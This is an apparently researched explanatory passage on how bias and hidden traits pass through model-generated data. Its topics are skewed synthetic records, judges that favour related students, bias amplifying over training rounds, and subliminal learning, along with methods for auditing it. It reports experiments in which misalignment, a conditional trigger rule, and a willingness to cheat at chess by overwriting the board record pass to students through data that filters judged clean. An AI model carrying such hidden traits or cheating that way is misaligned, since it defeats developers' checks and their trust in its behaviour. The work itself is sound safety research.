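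The team then tested whether the skew carried over to a *classifier*, a program that learns to sort records into categories. They started with 80 real records from COMPAS, the dataset on reoffending, and replaced some with planted records of Black defendants who had reoffended. Each model generated 5,000 records from these examples. The team trained a standard classifier on the generated records and tested it on data from real people. The plus and minus signs on the published racial gaps match the paper's formula only if its subtraction is reversed, so the table gives only the size of each gap. F1 is a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

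| Model that wrote the data | Gap in the data, 0% → 60% planted | Classifier's gap, 0% → 60% planted | Classifier's F1, 0% → 60% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 0.13 → 0.33 | 0.12 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 → 0.43 | 0.05 → 0.35 | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.14 → 0.41 | 0.23 → 0.43 | 0.54 → 0.53 |
| Qwen-70B | 0.51 → 0.85 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.56 |

The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the larger gap. Leaving race out of the classifier's inputs reduced the effect but did not remove it, probably because other columns were correlated with race.

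The size of the effect on the classifier is uncertain. In a separate comparison in the same paper, with Granite-8B, COMPAS and the same type of classifier, the gap started at 0.52 and fell to 0.41. Differences between batches of generated data may therefore be as large as the effect of the planted records.

Most of this skew is a reaction to the prompt rather than a trained value. Qwen-70B is a partial exception, because its data had a gap of 0.51 even with no planted records. In 95% of random samples of 80 real records, the gap in that direction was no more than 0.35. Part of Qwen's gap must therefore come from the model itself, either from a habit learned from its training corpus or from post-training.

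One defence, a filter for unusual records, removed at least 77% of the planted records but also 44% to 53% of the genuine ones. Recasens and colleagues also tried rebalancing the examples and adding instructions about fairness, but found that no single method controlled every measure of unfairness without reducing accuracy.

### Why a related judge may miss inherited bias

Developers often use a model to judge a student's answers because human judges are slow and expensive. *Preference leakage* occurs when the judge gives a student inflated scores because the judge is related to the student's teacher. The judge and teacher may be the same model, they may belong to the same model family, or one may have been trained on the other's output.

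Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two base models on each set of answers, then asked the three teachers to judge the students against one another. For a pair of teachers A and B, their score is

PLS = ½ × [(*W*ₐ − *M*ₐ) / *M*ₐ + (*W*ᵦ − *M*ᵦ) / *M*ᵦ]

*W*ₐ is the percentage of comparisons that A's student wins when A is the judge. *M*ₐ is the average of *W*ₐ and the percentage that A's student wins when B is the judge. *W*ᵦ and *M*ᵦ are the same quantities for B's student. If each teacher picks its own student in 60% of comparisons and the other's student in 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%, whereas the score is zero if the judges agree.

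| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with large scores include Gemini. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that these judges are impartial, since the measure can't detect a preference that two judges share.

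*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies of models favouring their own output often confused favouritism with real differences in quality. That objection is weaker here because both judges compare the same two students, and the better one should win with either judge.

For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, leakage increased with the share of synthetic data in the training mix, and there was no clear safe level. Leakage was 8.9% when the judges were closely related to the teachers and 2.8% when they were more distantly related. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers caused far more leakage (23.6%) than training on its choices between pairs of answers (5.2%).

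The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Style seems to be part of the reason, since rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for this pair from 17.5% to 9.0% in a later test with a newer Gemini judge.

These experiments measured judges' general preferences, not whether they overlook prejudice. Still, a developer who uses a model closely related to the teacher to check a student could get an overly favourable result, especially since leakage was greater on subjective criteria such as fairness than on completeness. A judge from an unrelated model family is better, as is a counterfactual test that needs no judge. Leakage may also build up when a model selects its own training data. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' preference for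 their own output grows when they score the answers used in their next round of training.

### Does bias grow over repeated rounds?

As generated text spreads, a student's output can become training data for the next model. Researchers have mostly studied whether this causes *model collapse*, in which models gradually lose quality and variety. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) examines whether it also increases bias.

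The study used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. After training on the human text, the model wrote new biographies for the next round of training. In some runs it continued from a human-written opening, so about half of the text was synthetic. In others it was given three human-written examples and wrote whole biographies. Some runs kept training the same model from round to round, while others started each round with a fresh copy.

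For each profession *c*, the researchers subtracted the model's accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's to get a difference *d*₍c₎. The overall gap is

Gap = √(average of *d*₍c₎² over all professions)

Squaring stops an advantage for men in one profession from cancelling out an advantage for women in another. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Training text | Start | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
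|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Human openings, same model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Whole biographies, same model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Human openings, fresh copies | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies, fresh copies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Synthetic text increased the gap in the first round in all four settings, while human text did not. Later rounds were less consistent. With human openings and the same model, the gap kept growing, and the shortfall in accuracy for male nurses rose from 8.8 to 42.8 points. With human openings and fresh copies, the gap mostly held steady after the first round.

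Bias ended well below its peak in only one synthetic setting, which used whole biographies and the same model. The model did not become fair in any useful sense, because its errors were only spread more evenly between men and women. By round five it had become worse at identifying professions, and it scored 24.6% on a four-option knowledge test, no better than guessing.

Fresh human data does not necessarily stop bias from growing. Li and colleagues mixed newly sampled real biographies with 50% synthetic ones from the neutral prompt over several rounds. The model's recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and its accuracy eventually declined for everyone. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) likewise found that fresh data slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it.

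A smaller synthetic share may be safer. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) found almost no loss of quality or variety in generated tweets when one-sixteenth of the newly added data was synthetic. The losses grew until the synthetic share reached about half, then levelled off. But this result comes from one dataset and concerns quality rather than bias, so it doesn't establish what share would be safe for bias.

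### Political leanings can grow, fade or reverse

Kovač and colleagues also followed political leanings over 20 generations of small models, starting from tweets by American senators. They varied the share of left-wing tweets in the human data from 0% to 100%. Strong leanings in either direction weakened as neutral tweets replaced extreme ones. A moderate left-wing leaning became stronger, while a moderate right-wing leaning became left-wing. Another model scored the tweets, so the exact point where "slightly right" became "slightly left" depends on its scoring.

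Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* reports a drift in the other direction. GPT-2, an early language model, leaned further right with each round of training on its own versions of American political news. Three countermeasures, including one that accumulated data over the rounds, failed to stop the drift even when they controlled model collapse.

Both studies used base models, so post-training can't have caused either drift. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* offers a way to think about the difference. It compares repeated training to human culture, in which each generation learns from the last. The learner's own habits affect the result in every round, so the final leaning may differ from that of the original data.

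There is separate evidence that post-training affects the politics of synthetic text. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write 56,700 news articles based on descriptions of 2,100 human ones. The post-trained models showed a consistent political bias and differed markedly from the base models. The study did not train student models on these articles. In the earlier experiment with Democratic and Republican survey answers, however, fine-tuning exaggerated an imbalance in its examples, so a student might well lean further than its teacher.

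Outside the laboratory, people also influence what goes into the next round of training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes work in which people select which outputs to keep. When several models train on one another's recycled data, the effect of that selection can strengthen, weaken or reverse. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* that users can affect the data without selecting anything. If a model serves one group badly, that group may use it less, leaving less data from that group to train the next version.

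## Can a trait pass through data that shows no sign of it?

A careful reader could in principle have found the bias in all of that synthetic data, say by comparing how often men and women were hired. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described a case where reading the data doesn't help. They prompted a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data whose content is unrelated to the trait.

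### How lists of numbers passed on a liking for owls

The experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers take one model and turn a copy of it into a teacher with some trait, using either a system prompt or fine-tuning.
2. The teacher does an unrelated task, such as continuing a short list of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
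4. A fresh copy of the original model trains on the remaining answers, without the prompt about owls. The researchers then ask for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Students also picked up preferences for several other animals and for trees. Cloud and colleagues trained a control student on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt, so training on numbers alone cannot explain the change.

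The researchers then tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. When a misaligned teacher wrote the numbers, its students became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code wrote step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. Students trained on these solutions still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

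The researchers also searched the data for traces of the traits. Other language models could not reliably detect any, even with examples in the prompt, and the researchers found none when they read many of the answers themselves.

### What happens when the data is code

Few developers train models on random numbers. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, reports the same effect for code and maths reasoning, which it presents as more realistic cases.

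Code is harder to clean than numbers because it contains comments, variable names and on-screen text, any of which could mention the trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, therefore repeated the code experiment with a stricter filter. A model prompted to love cats completed code templates from an earlier safety study. The team removed every answer containing the letters "cat", which would also exclude words like `category` and `location`, and then had GPT-5.4-nano look for subtler references. Students trained on the remaining code still acquired the preference for cats.

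In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) used prompts from the same safety study, with their own word filter and GPT-4.1 as a judge. They found transfer in all ten kinds of data they tried, including code, but the strength of the effect depends on the trait. Gisler and colleagues note that results in the original experiments with code and maths reasoning also varied from one animal to another.

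Both replications tested animal preferences by asking the student questions. They are good evidence that a code file can change a model trained on it. But neither team checked whether the student's own code changed, so we don't know whether the trait would appear there too.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If a student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher.

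To see why, treat all of a model's weights as one long list of numbers. Let *d* be the change that gave the teacher its trait, and let *δ* be the change from the student's first training step. The student starts at a distance |*d*| from the teacher. As Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) show in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, the squared distance then changes by

|*δ* − *d*|² − |*d*|² = |*δ*|² − 2 *δ*·*d*

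The dot product *δ*·*d* is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction. For a very small step, |*δ*|² is negligible, so the student gets closer whenever *δ*·*d* is positive.

A short calculation shows why it is positive in the simple case where training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. With step size *η*, training changes the student's weights by *δ* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*, which gives

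*δ*·*d* = *η* |*Jd*|²

The right-hand side can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change made no difference to its outputs on the training task. The calculation doesn't depend on what the outputs are about.

Suppose a toy model has two weights that both start at 0. The first controls how much the model likes owls, and the model outputs a number equal to the sum of the two. Training the teacher to like owls moves its weights to (1, 0), so it outputs 1. A student that learns to match this number will adjust both weights equally, and a small step might take it to (0.1, 0.1). The student's liking for owls has then risen from 0 to 0.1, although its training data contained only a number.

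A student can become more like its teacher overall while becoming less like it in some respects. The toy student's second weight also changed, although the teacher's never did. If that weight controlled a liking for cats, the student would have gained a preference that the teacher lacks.

The theorem has other limits. It covers only one very small training step, while real training takes many larger ones, and it doesn't predict how strong the trait will be. It also doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights, although the student weights that affect numbers may then have no connection with owls. The theorem doesn't directly cover the owl experiment either, because the system prompt used there changes the teacher's behaviour without changing its weights.

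Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. After the teacher learned to recognise digits, the student trained on images of random noise, learning only to match the teacher's three spare outputs. The student could then classify digits, although it had never trained on images of them.

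### What do the numbers carry?

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that does cover prompted teachers. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour towards some trait when added to its internal activity. The team calculated a vector for the teacher by recording a model's activity with and without the prompt about loving cats and taking the average difference. During training, the student's internal activity shifted in much the same direction as this vector.

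They then tested whether the vector was a cause. When they removed it from the teacher's activity while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. A prompt therefore seems to act much like a small internal change, which the student learns to copy.

This account could also explain why some preferences fail to pass. Across 16 animals in the model Qwen2.5-7B, students tended to acquire the preferences that the vector could produce by itself (a correlation of 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector produced no preference, and the students didn't acquire one either. But Feng and colleagues later got strong transfer for rabbits and frogs in the same model by changing the training settings. The vector test may therefore predict which preferences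 pass under particular training settings, rather than which can pass at all.

Other researchers have looked for the part of the data that carries the signal. Blank and colleagues describe an early proposal that some numbers are tied to animal words inside the model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. A later study found that the trait still transferred without those numbers. It traced the signal to a few places in the lists where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers.

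Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether an even simpler carrier, the frequency of each number, could transmit a trait. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's 10,000 answers, then built artificial lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in three small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger assistants had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers sharply reduced transfer. The carrier therefore seems to differ between models, which makes it hard to design one filter to remove it.

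Whatever carries the trait seems to depend on details of the weights that have no meaning in themselves. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of teacher and student models. Transfer increased by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

### Is the effect a side effect of cheap training?

Most of these experiments used *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's *rank* limits how many independent directions the change to each weight matrix can have. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. They concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA.

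Feng and colleagues found a flaw in that comparison. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, although low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on mentioned cats in 87% of answers, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, transfer was strong at every rank and when all the weights were trained. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times was much less effective at high ranks, so the number of different examples matters.

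One proposed explanation for the transfer is that restrictions on training favour simple solutions. A student model with plenty of freedom can memorise a small set of lists one by one, but a more restricted student needs a single change that accounts for all of them, and a liking for cats may be the simplest. Penalties that kept the student's changes small also increased transfer, although one might expect them to prevent side effects.

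The 87% figure comes from the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, which a developer would have no reason to choose. When Feng and colleagues chose the rate at which the student best predicted new number lists, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank, though preferences for cats and dolphins still followed the earlier pattern. Ordinary training may therefore transfer traits less strongly than the headline experiments suggest, at least with small datasets.

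Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appears only when the test resembles the training, a result that does not depend on the dispute over rank. One student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt. The rate was 19.9% when the prompt identified the model as ChatGPT and 12.9% with no system prompt. Egan and colleagues found that students trained on step-by-step reasoning likewise showed the preference more strongly when the test questions asked for reasoning. A developer who tests a student under only one prompt could miss a trait that appears under another.

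Whether a trait passes through also depends on the model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that prompted teachers passed on a meaningful preference in only one of the four models it tested.

### Can a trait reach a different model?

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. Only one pair of different models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, could pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI developed both from the same earlier version. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) also found no transfer between different base models. They trained a Nemotron model on text written by a Qwen model that was good at counting letters. The Nemotron student counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control.

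Feng and colleagues used far more data and found a weak effect from a Qwen model to a Llama model. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. After training, the Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. The researchers ran each setting once.

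Part of that gap may arise because Llama is slow to pick up traits from any teacher, even another Llama. Nief and colleagues found no transfer even between two copies of Llama 3.1, although Blank and colleagues did find some. Training a Llama student on a Llama teacher's numbers with the same settings would show how much of the gap comes from the mismatch between models.

Tang and colleagues studied the question more systematically, using small base models that differed in known ways. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of students with a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase among those students.

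| Teacher and student (Pythia unless stated) | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

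All these shares are well above chance, so a trait can pass between a teacher and student that don't share starting weights. But the medians leave out the students that failed to beat every control, so the typical effect across different models is even smaller than the medians. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia also came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

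Training on the same text may make two models similar enough for a trait to pass, even if they started from different weights. Among pairs of OLMo models with the same training text but different starting weights, 48% of students beat every control, compared with 37% among pairs with the same starting weights but different text. This fits the wording of the *Nature* version, which allows for "behaviourally matched" base models as well as identical ones.

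Tang and colleagues also found that teaching and learning a trait are separate abilities. In one experiment, they tested Pythia models from different stages of pretraining. The models became able to transmit a preference between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, and became able to acquire one later, between 2,000 and 4,000 steps. A model that fails to pass a trait to a copy of itself might therefore still pass it to another model.

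In another experiment, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The preference was partly visible in the data, though, because the probabilities included the one for "bear". When the team removed animal names from the calculation in a related test, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. A saved file contains only the tokens the teacher chose, so traits can't pass this way through ordinary artifacts.

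If the owner of the hiring app trains a standard ranking program on the 500 invented applicants, the main concern is the visible biases in the records, because the program doesn't share any weights with the language model that wrote them. Hidden traits would be a more realistic risk if the owner used the records to fine-tune a copy of that model.

### Names, summaries and faithful paraphrases

Some of the data that carries traits looks much like ordinary sample data. Egan and colleagues replaced the numbers with lists of words, such as colours, minerals and people's names. Lists of people's names strongly transferred a preference for each of the nine animals they tested, while colours and musical instruments gave more mixed results. Summaries of news stories were even less predictable, with a preference for whales passing almost every time and a preference for giraffes never passing.

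Gisler and colleagues set a harder test by fixing the meaning of the text in advance. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher with a preference for a particular animal was told to paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects without changing their meaning. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the team kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. Students trained on 10,000 examples, and a comparison group trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no preference.

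| Animal | Increase over the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (could be chance) |
| Elephant | 2.6 points |
| Wolf | 2.1 points |

The owl preference passed clearly through numbers but not detectably through paraphrases. Evidence from one kind of data is therefore a poor guide to whether a trait will pass through another kind.

The dolphin and eagle preferences passed from teacher to student even when the sentences insulted the animal. Students trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of statements such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures" still liked dolphins 18.1 points more than the comparison group did. For eagles, the increase was 12.8 points. When the neutral teacher paraphrased the same insults, there was no clear effect on the preference, so repeated mentions of the animal can't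 be the cause.

Hidden clues are harder to rule out in sentences than in numbers. A second AI judge rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted, but no person systematically checked them for faithfulness. Feng and colleagues found such clues in a related dataset, in which a teacher that favoured Catholicism answered ordinary questions. About one answer in 200 contained a suggestive word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they remade the data with a stricter judge, students trained with a rank-1 add-on mentioned Catholicism about half as often. Some apparently subliminal learning from ordinary text may therefore come from clues that the filter missed.

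### Skills, conditions and cheating

Dubiński and colleagues tested traits more complex than a favourite animal. In each row of the table below, the teacher and student started as copies of the same Qwen model.

| Behaviour | Original model | Student | Teacher | Student's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% | 11,000 written answers |
| Answers in French if the prompt has a female name | 0% | 23.5% | 95.5% | Probabilities for about 90,000 number lists |
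| Tries to cheat at chess | 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly always | Probabilities for 100,000 number lists |

The French experiment is relevant to the biased scoring functions because it shows that a student can learn a rule together with the condition that triggers it. The students never answered in French when the prompt contained a male name or no name, and they applied the rule to female names that the teacher had not been trained on. A tendency to treat applicants differently according to the sex their names suggest depends on the same kind of condition. But the researchers deliberately trained the rule into the teacher, so the experiment doesn't show that such rules often pass to students by accident.

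In the chess experiment, the model played against a chess program and could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board. Researchers steered the teacher to cheat and had it write number lists. The three students trained on these lists tried to cheat in 50.0% to 62.5% of 64 games each. Controls trained on numbers from unsteered or randomly steered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games. This experiment comes closest to testing whether a hidden trait would affect a student's files, because the students acted differently in a working computer environment, not just in the positions they took in a conversation.

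The last column of the table shows why these results have limited bearing on saved files. In the French and chess experiments, students had access to the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 next tokens, which a saved list of numbers doesn't record. When the team used only the finished lists for the French rule, they needed 4.5 million of them, and the student's rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training. A file records only the token chosen at each point, so the influence of the teacher's trait may be lost in random variation unless there are very many examples.

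Students trained on the teacher's probabilities partially learned a fourth skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network. Students trained on the teacher's finished text learned the right answer format but not the skill.

The same experiments cast doubt on steering vectors as a complete explanation. No system prompt that Dubiński and colleagues tried matched the students at counting letters. A single vector optimised directly for the task reached 48.8% accuracy, but it got no questions right when the correct count was higher than any in its training, whereas the student got 11.1% of them right.

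### Could a moral or political leaning pass this way?

The misaligned students are the best evidence that something like a value can pass through unrelated data. Misalignment affects a model's answers on many subjects, so a trait doesn't have to be as narrow as a favourite animal to pass through. The chess result supports the same conclusion, since a willingness to cheat concerns how a model behaves.

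Hatami and colleagues used models that process both images and text. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer faces with a certain feature, such as a beard, headwear or an open mouth. The teachers then counted coloured shapes and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. Students trained on these numbers could acquire the facial preferences, as well as preferences for animals, which increased by up to about 10 points. Even a small facial preference would matter in a tool that sorted applicants by photograph.

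There is much less evidence about the trained values that developers usually care about, such as fairness or political balance. Egan and colleagues warn that a politically biased model could pass its bias to a successor through code or maths reasoning, but they tested only animal preferences. A value such as fairness may be harder to pass on because it requires different behaviour in different situations. Feng and colleagues suggest that more complex traits may need different training settings, but their early results are mixed.

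The politically trained copies of Llama from the earlier experiment with Democratic and Republican survey answers could serve as teachers. Researchers could have each teacher write ordinary database code, then remove any political content and fine-tune fresh copies of the same model, the students, on the results. If the students' survey answers moved towards those of their own teachers, a political leaning would have passed through code. Running the test with finished files, ordinary training settings and several system prompts would show whether the effect matters in practice.

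That test works only if researchers already know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues have developed a method for finding an unknown one. They fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the resulting weight changes. If *c* is the size of the change in some direction for each dataset, the direction's inconsistency is

*ρ* = variance of *c* / (mean of *c*)²

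A hidden trait should affect every dataset in much the same way, while the skills that each task teaches should vary. Suppose the changes in one direction across three datasets are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and those in another are 1, 5 and 9. The inconsistency, measured as the variance divided by the squared mean, is about 0.007 for the first direction and 0.43 for the second, so the first is more likely to be the trait, even though its changes are smaller.

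The method uses this difference to estimate the trait's direction. When the team strengthened the change in that direction enough, the model began to mention its favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Removing the right amount of that change suppressed the preference without harming performance on the tasks they measured. But they tested the method on only one small model, and each teacher had the same system prompt for all its tasks. The method could miss a leaning that a teacher shows only in some kinds of work, which the results on deployment contexts suggest might happen.

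## How can value propagation be measured?

*Value propagation* occurs when a norm or leaning passes from a model into a file, and from that file into whatever uses it next. It is hard to measure because a model's output changes for many reasons unrelated to values. Running the same prompt twice can produce different programs, and so can trivially rewording it. A researcher has to show that a difference between files is larger than this background variation before asking what caused it.

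### A procedure in six steps

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model writes a different scoring function when the hiring app's owner signs the request "Ahmed" instead of "Andrew". A full measurement would go as follows:

1. Fix the task, including the request, the model version and the settings.
2. Change one irrelevant detail, here the name. Make some control edits too, such as a second name from each group or a neutral rewording.
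3. Send each exact prompt many times.
4. Score every file by the same rule, without telling the scorer which prompt produced it.
5. Compare the difference between the names with the difference that chance and the control edits produce.
6. Follow the file into its next use. Run the function on applicants, or train a model on the data, and check whether the difference survives.

The number of repeats determines how small an effect the researcher can find. Suppose 20% of the functions penalise employment gaps under one name, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% under the other. The usual approximation for the number of functions needed per name is

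*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. CrowdStrike had about 250 answers per configuration, too few to detect a difference of this size reliably.

### What should the comparison be?

Repeating a prompt shows how much the output varies when the input stays the same. Setting a model to be deterministic doesn't eliminate this variation. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites tests in which the accuracy of models set this way varied by up to 15% between runs. Its own audit reports the variation between runs alongside each estimate and uses two names per group, so that an effect specific to one name isn't mistaken for an effect of race or sex.

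But repeats alone are not enough, because changing a name or a pronoun also changes the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after the swap and in 14.1% after a paraphrase of one sentence. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not by itself evidence of sex bias.

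The size of an edit also affects how many answers change. In one of Yang and colleagues' medical tasks, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% when it altered 60%. They therefore match each paraphrase to the real edit by the number of tokens changed. When they applied this method to an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical advice, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than repeated sampling would produce, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline.

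A test this strict might miss real bias, so the team also checked that it could detect some. When they asked the small model whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of its answers, as it should. The test also found a bias in biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn an even chance into 38%. Counting changed answers would have made this bias look negligible, because Qwen3-32B was usually so certain that its final answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than with a paraphrase.

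That more sensitive measure uses the model's probabilities for a few fixed answers, but a request for a database schema has no fixed set of answers. For files, researchers have to repeat the same request many times and count features in the results. They also need a baseline of paraphrased requests, since wording also affects code. *Code Roulette* (2025) found that heavy typing errors in a request reduced the similarity between the new program and the original to about 0.3. Synonyms and paraphrases had weaker but still statistically significant effects.

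A placebo word is another possible control. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the placebo "standing" at the same place in a sentence. On average across five models, the accuracy score changed by 0.025 for "White", 0.102 for "Black" and −0.008 for "standing". Adding a word therefore can't by itself explain the shift for "Black".

The form of the task can affect results as much as the detail being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, revisited a report that models favour minority applicants for charity when rating them one at a time but penalise some of them when ranking them side by side. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect in the study, and models nearly always recognised an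 undisguised audit. A test of generated code should therefore use requests that a client might really send and vary the order of any listed attributes.

### A worked case: 30.73 million programs

In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) report a very large audit of this kind. They gave seven models 542 short programming problems, and each prompt assigned the model a persona with one of 20 gender labels, 112 countries or 234 occupations. The problems stayed the same across personas, so the persona should have made no difference to the code.

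The team ran the 30.73 million resulting programs and used two main scores. The *pass rate* is the share of programs that pass the problem's tests. *CodeBLEU* measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution in its wording, structure and handling of data. Good code can still get a low CodeBLEU score, since a problem can have many good solutions.

Differences between the countries' average scores don't by themselves show that country has an effect, because the averages would spread out even if it had none. Each country had fewer programs than the other labels, and an average of few programs varies more by chance than an average of many.

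A *shuffling test* estimates how much spread to expect from chance:

1. Subtract each problem's average score from the scores of its programs, so that differences between problems don't count.
2. Average the results for each label, and calculate the standard deviation of these averages. This is the observed spread, σ₍obs₎.
3. Within each problem, shuffle the scores among the labels at random and calculate the spread again. Each label keeps the same number of programs, but any real link between label and score disappears.
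4. Repeat the shuffle 1,000 times to get the typical chance spread, σ₍null₎, and count how often chance produces a spread as large as the observed one.

The *excess dispersion* is the spread that remains after removing the part expected from chance:

σ₍excess₎ = √max(0, σ₍obs₎² − σ₍null₎²)

The formula subtracts squares because the squared spreads of independent sources of variation add together. Suppose the occupation averages have a spread of 0.50 points and shuffling gives 0.40. The ratio of observed to chance spread is 1.25, and the excess is √(0.25 − 0.16) = 0.30 points. If the country averages have a spread of 0.80 and shuffling also gives 0.80, the ratio is 1 and the excess is zero, even though the country averages have a larger spread than the occupation averages.

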